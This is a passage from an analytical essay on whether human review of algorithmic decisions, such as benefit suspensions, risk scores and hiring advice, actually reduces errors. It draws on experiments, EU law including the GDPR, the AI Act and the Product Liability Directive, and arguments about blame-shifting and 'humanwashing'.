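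Regulators can use the judgment in one case to inform other companies of their duties to customers. Twelve days after the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote about it to the trade body that represents credit agencies. Such a letter does not reopen any individual customer's case.

The best legal argument for the 72 silent claimants may rest on the GDPR's general duty of accuracy rather than the rules on automated decisions. Every controller must take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Once eight reviews have shown that the office misreads an employer's records, it can hardly claim to have taken those steps if it leaves the other 72 records unchanged. The argument would fail if the records were correct and the office had merely set its threshold too low, because the claimants would then be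 contesting a policy rather than an error in their data.

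## What happens when people review algorithmic decisions

A reviewer can protect a claimant only if she notices that the system is wrong, whether she reviews the decision before payments stop or after the claimant complains. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals notice when a system is wrong. It gave recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany advice from either fair or discriminatory software, and published its conclusions in January 2025.

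### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public played job and loan applicants. They did sums for five minutes, and in a separate game decided how much of a loan's proceeds to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted which applicants would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

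Then 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of these, 460 chose alone, 474 saw the fair version's grades and 477 saw the generic version's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who chose between two applicants without the software favoured women and Germans. The fair version of the software removed the bias against men but not the bias over nationality. With the generic version, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed each version in 55 per cent of cases. Tossing a coin would have matched the software's choice in 50 per cent.

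These professionals rejected the advice nearly half the time, but its bias still affected their decisions because they did not target the biased recommendations. A regulator who saw only their override rate might have mistaken it for vigorous oversight. The warning did not stop the bias from affecting their decisions, which is a problem for the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

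The set-up may have made the professionals look worse than they are. They earned nothing for being fair, and they had no information about the applicants that the software lacked, whereas a real recruiter can call a former employer. The lack of pay for fairness is realistic enough, though. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

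Researchers at the University of Washington reached a similar result with race. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, four of whom had equal credentials, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations. One remedy the team identified reduced the bias by 13 per cent.

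### Social workers who knew something the software did not

The results were better in a field trial where the reviewers had information of their own. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers discuss reports of suspected abuse or neglect each weekday and decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years.

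The software calculated the score mainly from the family's past contact with the agency. It did not use the caller's new allegation, which the team heard read aloud before anyone looked up the score. A child with no history could therefore get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required to be investigated, while a long history could produce a high score even if the new call described nothing that counted as abuse. The agency trained its staff on examples like these.

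The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams that could see the score did not carry out more investigations overall or simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that with the score they no longer had to search for the family's history, so they could consider what had changed.

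Grimon and Mills's trial tested the effect of giving software to people who already make a decision, whereas a guarantee of human intervention adds a person to a decision that software could make. The trial could not include a group in which the software decided alone, because this was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills conclude from simulations that the teams with the score would have done better than the score alone. This is plausible because the teams knew about the allegation, and it fits De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in which child-welfare screeners overrode faulty scores.

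### Judges who depart from the score

American judges also use scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these scores in *Man and Machine*. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, a court supplied the recommendations of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withheld them in others. The decisions followed the tool 70 per cent of the time, but the error rates in the two groups did not differ significantly. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence about other judges.

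The tool alone would apparently have done worse. In an analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than human decisions did and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. When a judge released a defendant against the tool's recommendation, human involvement constrained the decision in practice.

Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations and had information it lacked. Only some of them used that information well enough to outperform the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose files showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct.

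In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from a tool's sentencing advice in patterns related to the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. Most of these patterns led to shorter sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones. The tool's influence also declined over time, although critics often fear that judges will come to depend on such tools.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on algorithms and should calm fears of automation bias. Their conclusion seems fair for American judges, who are used to making the final decision and often disagree with the tools. It is less reassuring for a benefits officer who handles 500 claims a day and whose supervisor tracks that number.

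### Deference, distrust and selective adherence

Earlier experiments found that people sometimes trusted algorithms too much and sometimes too little. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiments on pretrial release, participants read a description of a defendant and estimated the risk, some with the help of an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Barot adds that participants could not judge how well they or the algorithm had performed, and that their own biases against certain defendants amplified the algorithm's.

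Wrong software recommendations can mislead doctors too. Barot describes a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Overall, clinicians who saw a software recommendation did about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the software. But when the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who worked alone. The overall results concealed this harm, which occurred in the cases where patients needed a reviewer.

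People may follow bad advice whether they think it comes from a machine or a person. In another 2021 study that Barot discusses, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower if they thought it came from AI, but bad advice led to worse diagnoses under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed their own view, rather than because they deferred to an algorithm.

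People can also distrust software too much. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) had participants choose between human and algorithmic forecasts. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to choose the human forecasts, even when these were wrong up to twice as often. Similarly, a benefits officer who remembers one plainly mistaken flag may clear the next ten flagged claimants regardless of what their files contain.

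Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no general automation bias among the civil servants they studied. They also examined *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches what one already believes. For example, an officer might immediately confirm flags against foreign claimants but check flags against everyone else more carefully. Her overall override rate could look normal, so the office would have to compare her override rates for the two groups to detect the problem.

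In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' own preferences affected their choices, but no more strongly with software than without it. The fair version of the software therefore did not give them a new way to discriminate, as some researchers had feared it would, but it also did not stop them from acting on their preferences.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. In these studies, according to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. They fell short of that benchmark in decision tasks but exceeded it in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to fall short when the AI was better than the people and to exceed the benchmark when it was not.

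Comparing people who use software with the software alone is a demanding test. Green and Chen's participants did better with the software than without it, but still worse than the software alone. It is nevertheless the right comparison for a guarantee of human intervention, because without one a benefits office would probably let software suspend payments by itself.

### Polish clerks and Dutch tax officials

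Polish employment offices that sorted job seekers into three categories let clerks change the result, but the clerks had little time or information to review it. They changed it in just under 1 per cent of cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Other figures are higher, but still below 4 per cent.

The clerks agreed so often because they mostly lacked the time to consider each case. They also feared trouble from supervisors and were supposed to type a justification for any change, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains. Their agreement did not mean they admired the system. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local offices said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

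Automation bias is therefore a poor explanation for much of what happened in Poland. A clerk can think the computer is wrong and still press "accept" because disagreeing is slow and risky. Training her to be more sceptical would not help. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, finds more generally that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee an algorithm. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking.

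Clerks in many offices effectively left the decision to the computer, while those in other offices treated its result as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to suit the job seeker. The system was partly meant to standardise decisions, so even the better reviews defeated that purpose.

The clerks' review did not protect the job seekers whom the scoring treated badly. Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the category for which offices had little to offer. The constitutional court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament should have specified which data the system could use, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

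In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a model that scored applications by the risk that they were inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). When someone received a high score, an official had to review the case by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the official received no information about why the score was high.

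Suppose such an official opens a file and finds a missing signature. If she doesn't know that the applicant's nationality raised the score, she can't discount the suspicion on that basis. She may reasonably assume that the computer has detected something serious, and treat the missing signature as confirmation. The manual review can then make the case against the family look stronger than it is.

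The model also changed with experience and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch nationals. Amnesty International calls this a discriminatory loop. Reviewers can contribute to such a loop. If a model learns from their findings, a weak review is worse than none, because every mistaken suspicion they confirm trains the model to flag similar cases.

### When review reduces errors

Whether a reviewer helps depends mainly on three numbers:

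- *e* is the system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns.

After the review, the errors she missed remain, which is *e*(1 − *h*) of all outputs. She has also added new errors by overturning correct outputs, which is (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

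*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose that the benefits office's officers catch 40 per cent of wrong flags and wrongly release 1 per cent of correct ones. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 daily flags are wrong, the system makes 100 errors a day. The officers catch 40 of these and miss 60. They also release 19 of the 1,900 people whom the system flagged correctly. Review therefore reduces the daily errors from 100 to 79, and the error rate from 5 to 3.95 per cent.

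If only 1 per cent of flags are wrong, the officers are just as good as before but have only 20 errors to find. They catch eight and miss 12, and they release about 20 of the 1,980 people whom the system flagged correctly. Review has therefore raised the number of errors from 20 to about 32, and the error rate from 1 to 1.59 per cent.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, if *e* > *f*/(*f* + *h*). For these officers, the break-even error rate is about 2.4 per cent.

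The break-even point is much higher for a careless reviewer. If she overturns correct and incorrect outputs equally often, *h* equals *f* and the break-even point is 50 per cent, so she makes any system that is right more than half the time less accurate. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment may have been nearly this indiscriminate. They departed from the advice 45 per cent of the time, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it.

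A reviewer who approves everything does less damage by this measure, because *h* and *f* are both zero and the error rate doesn't change. But she still costs money, and may make the decision look as if someone had checked it.

Few people would consider a wrongful suspension and a missed fraud equally bad, but counting errors gives them equal weight. A claimant who wrongly loses her payment may be unable to pay rent, while an office that wrongly keeps paying someone may be able to recover the money. If a wrongful suspension is *w* times as bad as a missed fraud, review does more good than harm when *weh* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. When 1 per cent of flags are wrong, the officers spare eight people a wrongful suspension and wrongly dismiss about 20 correct flags, so review does more good than harm if *w* is larger than about 2.5.

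| Share of 2,000 flags that are wrong | Wrongful suspensions prevented | Correct flags released | Final error rate | Review pays if a wrongful suspension is worse than a missed fraud by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 6.9% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | 3.95% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 1.59% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 20 | 1.06% | 25 |

A factor of 2.5 is easy to defend for a benefit that people live on, and a factor of 25 is harder to defend but not absurd. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At that ratio, these officers would be worth having as long as more than about 0.25 per cent of flags were wrong.

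The same arithmetic applies to very poor systems, but withdrawing them is a better remedy than adding a reviewer. A Danish model was designed to identify people who had moved abroad while still receiving benefits. Amnesty International found that 90 per cent of the cases the model opened did not involve fraud, according to Fortune (2024). Opening a case does not in itself stop a payment, so investigators could still clear those people. But if an office had suspended payments to everyone the model flagged, and its reviewers had caught only 40 per cent of the errors, 54 per cent of the final decisions would still have been wrong.

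### What changes as systems become more accurate

As a system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more chances to spoil a correct result. This helps explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was better than the people. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to worse outcomes once people review their output.

The court studies may therefore be a poor guide to future systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk tools in use today rely on old statistical methods rather than machine learning and predict only moderately well. This leaves judges plenty of errors to correct. If a court adopted a much more accurate tool, a judge who reviewed its predictions in the same way could go from correcting errors to introducing them.

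The relevant *e* is the error rate among the outputs that people review, which can be high even if the system is right about almost everyone. Suppose that the benefits model checks 400,000 claims a night and flags 2,000 of them, 200 wrongly. Its supplier can truthfully say that it wrongly flags only one claim in every 2,000 it checks. But the officers see only the flagged claims, and one in ten of those was flagged wrongly. At that rate their review clearly helps, so a fall in the overall error rate is not enough reason to dismiss it.

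The calculation also assumes that officers keep catching the same share of errors as the system improves. They may well catch a smaller share, because the obvious mistakes will be gone and an officer who has seen 300 correct flags in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. If *h* falls from 40 to 10 per cent while 1 per cent of flags are wrong, the officers prevent two wrongful suspensions a day. A wrongful suspension would then have to be about ten times as bad as a missed fraud to justify the review.

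One solution is to review fewer decisions. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 flags are wrong, and that 12 of these 20 are among 200 claims in which two official records conflict. If the officers review only those 200 claims, they catch about five errors and release two people whom the system flagged correctly. This leaves 17 errors, compared with 20 with no review and 32 if the officers review every flag. Each officer also has nine minutes per claim instead of 54 seconds, and so should catch more than 40 per cent of the errors.

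The Colorado trial offers some support for this approach, because the gains were concentrated in the more complex referrals, including those the social workers were unsure about. But an office can target its reviews only if it can tell in advance where the system is likely to be wrong. The model's confidence is not always a good guide, since it may assign high confidence to wrong results for everyone who works for one employer. In the EU, a law would also have to authorise the other 1,800 suspensions. Requiring a person in every decision may lead to more errors than allowing this division of work, so a legislature would have to defend that requirement on other grounds, such as giving claimants a hearing.

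### Working conditions that raise the share of errors caught

An office should want its reviewers to catch more errors without also overturning more correct results. Making reviewers more suspicious in general increases both. In the psychiatric study, clinicians who were more familiar with such software followed it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Because most flags are correct, wrongly overturning even a small share of them can cancel much of the benefit of review. If the benefits officers wrongly released 2 per cent of correct flags instead of 1 per cent, their review would cut a 5 per cent error rate only to 4.9 per cent.

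The rate at which an officer wrongly releases correct flags is also harder to measure than *h*. An office can estimate *h* by planting 40 errors in the queue, but an officer who wrongly releases 1 per cent of correct flags would probably make no mistakes on 40 planted ones. The office would need to plant about 1,000 to see ten such mistakes.

Reviewers seem to benefit most from information the software did not use. The Colorado teams knew the allegation, and the better judges picked out relevant facts from the file. The recruiters in the experiment saw only what the software had used. Extra information is not enough by itself, since an address distracted other judges. Reviewers also need to know what the software has considered, as the Colorado teams did, so they can look for what is missing. The Dutch officials had the file but did not know what the software had considered.

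Gaube and colleagues' results support having reviewers record their own view before they see the algorithm's recommendation. This takes time, and Barot reports from other experiments that people who must decide very quickly tend to follow the algorithm.

Barot also finds that who is blamed for errors affects reviewers' judgement. A reviewer is safer agreeing with the algorithm if her employer blames it for errors she accepts but blames her for errors she introduces. The Polish clerks were in roughly this position, which is another reason for managers to check accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones.

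Discussing cases in a group may help, although the evidence for this is weaker. Grimon and Mills found that the software improved equity more in larger teams. But they did not randomly assign workers to teams, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways. Four benefits officers could not discuss 2,000 claims a day, which is another reason to give them a shorter list.

In follow-up interviews, recruiters and bankers asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and for information on how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

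Feedback can mislead, however, if it covers only some of the decisions. Courts learn when a defendant they released commits another crime, but not whether a defendant they jailed would have committed one. A benefits office will eventually discover some of the overpayments that an officer allowed to continue, but a claimant she wrongly suspended may never complain. If the office passes on only the errors it discovers, the officer will learn to suspend more people. To give her balanced feedback, the office also has to recheck a random sample of the suspensions she confirmed.

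## Whether the guarantee protects people or shields institutions

An office that rechecks its reviewers' decisions may find that the reviewers miss most of the system's errors. It can then improve the review, stop using the system, or change nothing and point out that a human approves every decision. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks oversight laws make the last option too easy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), he argues that requiring human review can leave people worse off than not requiring it.

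### Green's argument

The argument has three premises:

- Legislators rely on human oversight to make government algorithms acceptable.
- People cannot oversee algorithms in the way the rules require.
- The rules therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, and move blame from the institutions that chose them to front-line staff.

Green bases his claim about legislators on 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does; 14 stress that staff keep their discretion; and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test whether people can oversee a system before the agency uses it.

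Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American risk assessment tools that Green included because they were controversial, so the sample is not random. The survey also predates the final AI Act, which combines human oversight with other requirements and aims it mainly at the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. Article 22 of the GDPR supports Green's argument better, because adding a person to a decision takes it outside the article.

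Green's claim about what people can do rests on experiments and court data like those already described. He also doubts that making oversight "meaningful" would help. Judges can already override risk scores, and many have done so to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Agencies usually buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

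But the evidence is more mixed than "cannot" suggests. Green himself cites the child-welfare screeners who overrode many faulty scores, and the later Colorado trial, in which staff knew things the software did not, also suggests that oversight can help. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works. This justifies testing oversight before relying on it, but not concluding that it generally fails.

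Green uses *State v. Loomis* (2016) to show how oversight makes systems look acceptable. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but relied on judges' discretion and a list of written warnings to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and has to be good enough to do so if it may. This slightly oversimplifies the choice, since a score could reasonably tip a close case without determining the sentence alone, but Green is right that discretion does not make a bad score better.

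His best example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. The city did, however, pay the man $300,000 in 2024 to settle his lawsuit.

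These cases show officials using a human reviewer as an excuse, but not that an oversight rule caused anyone to adopt a bad system, which is the hardest part of Green's argument to prove.

### When a weak safeguard beats none

One reply to Green is that poor review may still be better than none. In Michigan, fraud findings that a person had reviewed were often wrong, but those the computer made alone were wrong far more often.

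Green could answer that this is the wrong comparison. He wants governments to ask whether they should use the system at all, not to keep it and remove the reviewers. A promise of human review may stop them from asking that question.

Suppose that 200 of the benefits office's 2,000 daily flags are wrong and its hurried officers catch 20 of them. If the legislature would have allowed the model without human review, requiring review saves 20 people a day from a wrongful suspension. If it would have refused to, the requirement is the reason that the other 180 wrongly lose their payments.

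Let *p* be the probability that the legislature would have refused. On average, the requirement then prevents 20(1 − *p*) wrongful suspensions a day and causes 180*p*, so it does more harm than good if *p* exceeds 10 per cent. This calculation favours Green's argument, because it assumes that the office would wrongly suspend nobody without the model and ignores any fraud that the model catches. But it shows that a weak safeguard can be better than none once a system is in place and still do harm by helping to get the system adopted.

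### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues explain why legislators expect more from a human reviewer than she can deliver. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what people and machines did well in air traffic control. Engineers came to call such lists "MABA-MABA", short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are fast and consistent, while people are flexible and can handle unfamiliar cases. Legislators who reason from such lists may expect that adding a person to a rigid machine will produce decisions that are fast, consistent and flexible.

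Crootof and colleagues call this the *MABA-MABA trap*. The person and the machine change each other's work, so the combination can have faults that neither had alone. At the benefits office, an officer can be flexible only if she has time to learn what is unusual about a claim, but the model's speed leaves her 54 seconds. If she then releases one claimant and suspends another in the same position, the office also loses the model's consistency.

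Managers may also take more risks because she is there. Suppose they lower the threshold because they expect officers to catch the extra mistakes. The list grows from 2,000 flags to 3,000, and the wrong flags from 200 to 600. Four officers now have 36 seconds per claim. If they still catch one wrong flag in ten, they save 60 people, and 540 wrongly lose their payments. With the old threshold and no officers, 200 people would have wrongly lost theirs.

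The 2017 collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* shows a similar problem. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had put it into manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

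Crootof and colleagues want legislators to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and do not conclude that people should leave the loop. Their models are railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, which may not transfer easily to a benefits office. Everyone can see a collision, but a wrongful suspension of benefits looks like a correct one until somebody opens the file.

### The moral crumple zone

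A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to the person nearest an automated system, who takes the blame when the system fails. This protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. Newspapers blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that people judged them as if they had information and control that they lacked because of the plant's design.

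Suppose that a claimant loses her home after a wrongful suspension and a newspaper takes up her case. The file shows that an officer clicked "confirm" at 10.42, but not who set the threshold, who decided that four officers were enough, or how many other claims were waiting. The manager can truthfully tell the newspaper that a trained officer approved the suspension and that the office is investigating that officer.

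Better records would make this harder. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about disaster-management technology, suggests logging both an operator's approval of a decision and what she could see when she gave it. At the benefits office, the log should also include the length of her queue. Records do less to stop a software company from disclaiming responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends an unsuitable medicine and a nurse in the loop who is blamed for not catching it.

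Overseers may not assign more responsibility to an AI system or its developer when they have less power to intervene. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw an AI system that left them six, four, two or only one possible intervention. Those with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible than the others did. The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show how a court or an employer would divide the blame.

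### Five places to look for a failure

Sometimes the operator is at fault, along with several other people. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash to illustrate five categories of failure. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, because nobody had programmed it to recognise a jaywalker. It warned the employee at the wheel 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, allegedly at her phone, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything.

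| Where the failure occurs | Uber's car | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | The software misclassified the pedestrian | The model misreads one employer's records |
| The process | The warning left no time to react | Officers have 54 seconds per claim |
| The link between person and machine | The set-up let the employee watch a video | The screen shows "suspend" before the payslips |
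| The person | The employee was not watching the road | An officer stops reading after 300 correct flags |
| Outside pressures | The law did not hold the company accountable, in the researchers' view | Ministers demand a fixed saving from fraud checks |

The list is most useful to an investigator who would otherwise stop at "human error". Chiodo and colleagues go too far on the last row when they write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any form. Prosecutors charged the employee, not the company, but Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family within weeks.

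Chiodo and colleagues also classify human roles by treating the person as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source of answers that a program can consult. A consultation is *real* only if different answers could lead to different results. In *trivial monitoring*, the program never makes a real consultation, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In *endpoint action*, it makes exactly one, at the end. In *involved interaction*, it makes several and continues computing in between.

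Under this classification, stopping the program does not count as a result, so an officer who can only accept or reject a suspension could be a trivial monitor. Yet the officer's decision matters to the claimant, whose rent gets paid if the suspension is rejected.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, but claim it brings an unavoidable trade-off between legal responsibility and technical explainability. Suppose an officer answers 20 questions from the model while it assesses a claim. The questions and answers explain much of how the model reached its result, but it is hard to tell which answer or intermediate calculation led to a wrongful suspension. If the officer only signs at the end, her contribution is clear, but the model's reasoning stays hidden.

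The mathematics does not prove this trade-off, and an office could reduce it. With a full record, it could rerun the claim 20 times, changing one of the 20 yes-or-no answers each time, to see which answers mattered on their own. The cause would be harder to find if several answers had combined to produce the error, because 20 such answers have 1,048,576 possible combinations.

The trade-off also matters less if the law does not need to find one person to blame. Chiodo and colleagues point to English cases about workers who had breathed asbestos while working for several employers and developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. Nobody could prove which employer had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A few months later, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the whole sum from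 any one employer. A rule like Parliament's would suit benefits claimants, who could recover full compensation from the benefits office and leave it to recover a share from the software supplier.

### Humanwashing

An institution can also benefit from its human reviewer before anything goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues call it *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, when language about a "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without disclosing its weaknesses. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. If the benefits office advertised that "a trained officer approves every suspension", the statement would be true, but it would still be humanwashing if the office knew that its officers caught only one wrong flag in ten and didn't disclose it.

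Wilson and colleagues would rather not use the word "loop" for decisions. In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, so there is a real loop with a place for a person in it. They see nothing comparable in deployed decision systems. That is too sweeping, because the model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal changed with experience. Their stronger objection is that "human in the loop" leaves unclear whether the machine waits for a person or acts unless a person stops it.

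The word "humanwashing" also suggests an intention to mislead, which many of the recruiters the ICO interviewed apparently did not have. A regulator would do better to ask for evidence than to look for bad faith.

### Who pays when a reviewer misses an error

Calling a system "human in the loop" could also have helped companies legally. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to prove that someone's fault in using AI had harmed them. It excluded systems that only advised a person who then made the decision. Wilson and colleagues note that this exclusion gave companies a reason to mention a human in the loop without saying what the human did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which removed that incentive along with the proposed help for claimants.

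The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that was not careless must still compensate people for certain kinds of harm from a defective product. A third party's mistake that contributed to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

Suppose the eye-screening tool is defective and misses a patient's disease, and the ophthalmologist who checks the image misses it too. If the patient loses her sight, she can claim full compensation from the manufacturer. She has to show that the tool was defective and caused her injury. However, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer could argue that the tool was safe as long as a doctor read every image, as the manual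 required. That defence is weaker if the manufacturer could foresee that hospitals would buy the tool to avoid having doctors read the images.

The directive does little for a benefits claimant because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a missed payment. She would have to claim against the office. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller must compensate people for damage it causes by breaking the regulation. In *juris* (2024, case C-741/21), the CJEU held that a controller cannot avoid liability just by showing that an employee failed to follow its instructions.

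So the officer's mistake does not protect the office, but the claimant still has to prove a breach of the GDPR. She might show that the review was a token one, or that the office kept using an employer's figure it knew to be wrong. If a competent officer examined her claim properly and came to the wrong conclusion, she would have to rely on national rules about mistakes by public bodies.

This complicates the idea of the moral crumple zone. The law usually makes the institution pay, rather than the officer. She is more likely to lose her job or reputation or, as in the Uber case, to face a criminal charge. An institution may find it cheaper to pay an occasional claimant and discipline an occasional officer than to hire 41 more officers.

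### Four ways to make the guarantee bind

Green wants to replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would accept a mostly automated process with light supervision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have only people decide. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only after experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's written justification, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

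The experiments need not take long. If benefits officers reviewed 740 test files, half of them containing an error, at their usual 54 seconds each, the test would take about 11 hours in total. It would measure the share of errors they catch to within roughly five percentage points. The report, the consultation and the vote would take far longer, and the agency would have to wait for them even if the tool was good.

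The best objection to Green's rule is that it requires proof only for new systems, so an untested human process stays in place by default, even if it is worse. A laboratory test also could not have shown that risk scores would reduce children's injuries in Colorado, which the county learned only by using them. The rule would therefore need an exception for limited trials. Public approval also has a weakness, because voters may not mind if a model wrongly suspends people they already suspect of cheating.

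*Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) treats human intervention less as an individual right than as part of the controller's duty to show that it complies with the GDPR. Its main tool is the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing. Unlike Article 22, the relevant part of Article 35 does not contain the word "solely", so a benefits office must carry out an assessment even if officers genuinely decide every claim.

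Lazcoz and de Hert argue that the office should keep assessing its reviewers for as long as it uses the system. Nobody can tell from one decision whether a reviewer was deferring to the system, but a pattern across thousands may reveal it. If the assessment shows that a reviewer's involvement is meaningless, the office should redesign the work. If no redesign helps and no exception in Article 22 applies, the office must stop using the system.

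The proposal requires the office to measure continuously and do a good deal of paperwork. A more serious problem is that the office assesses its own reviews. If it finds them meaningless, it may have to shut down the system, so it has a strong incentive to choose a test that its officers will pass. Lazcoz and de Hert concede that these assessments are mainly self-assessment, although a data protection authority can check them. The proposal would constrain the office much more if someone outside it planted the errors.

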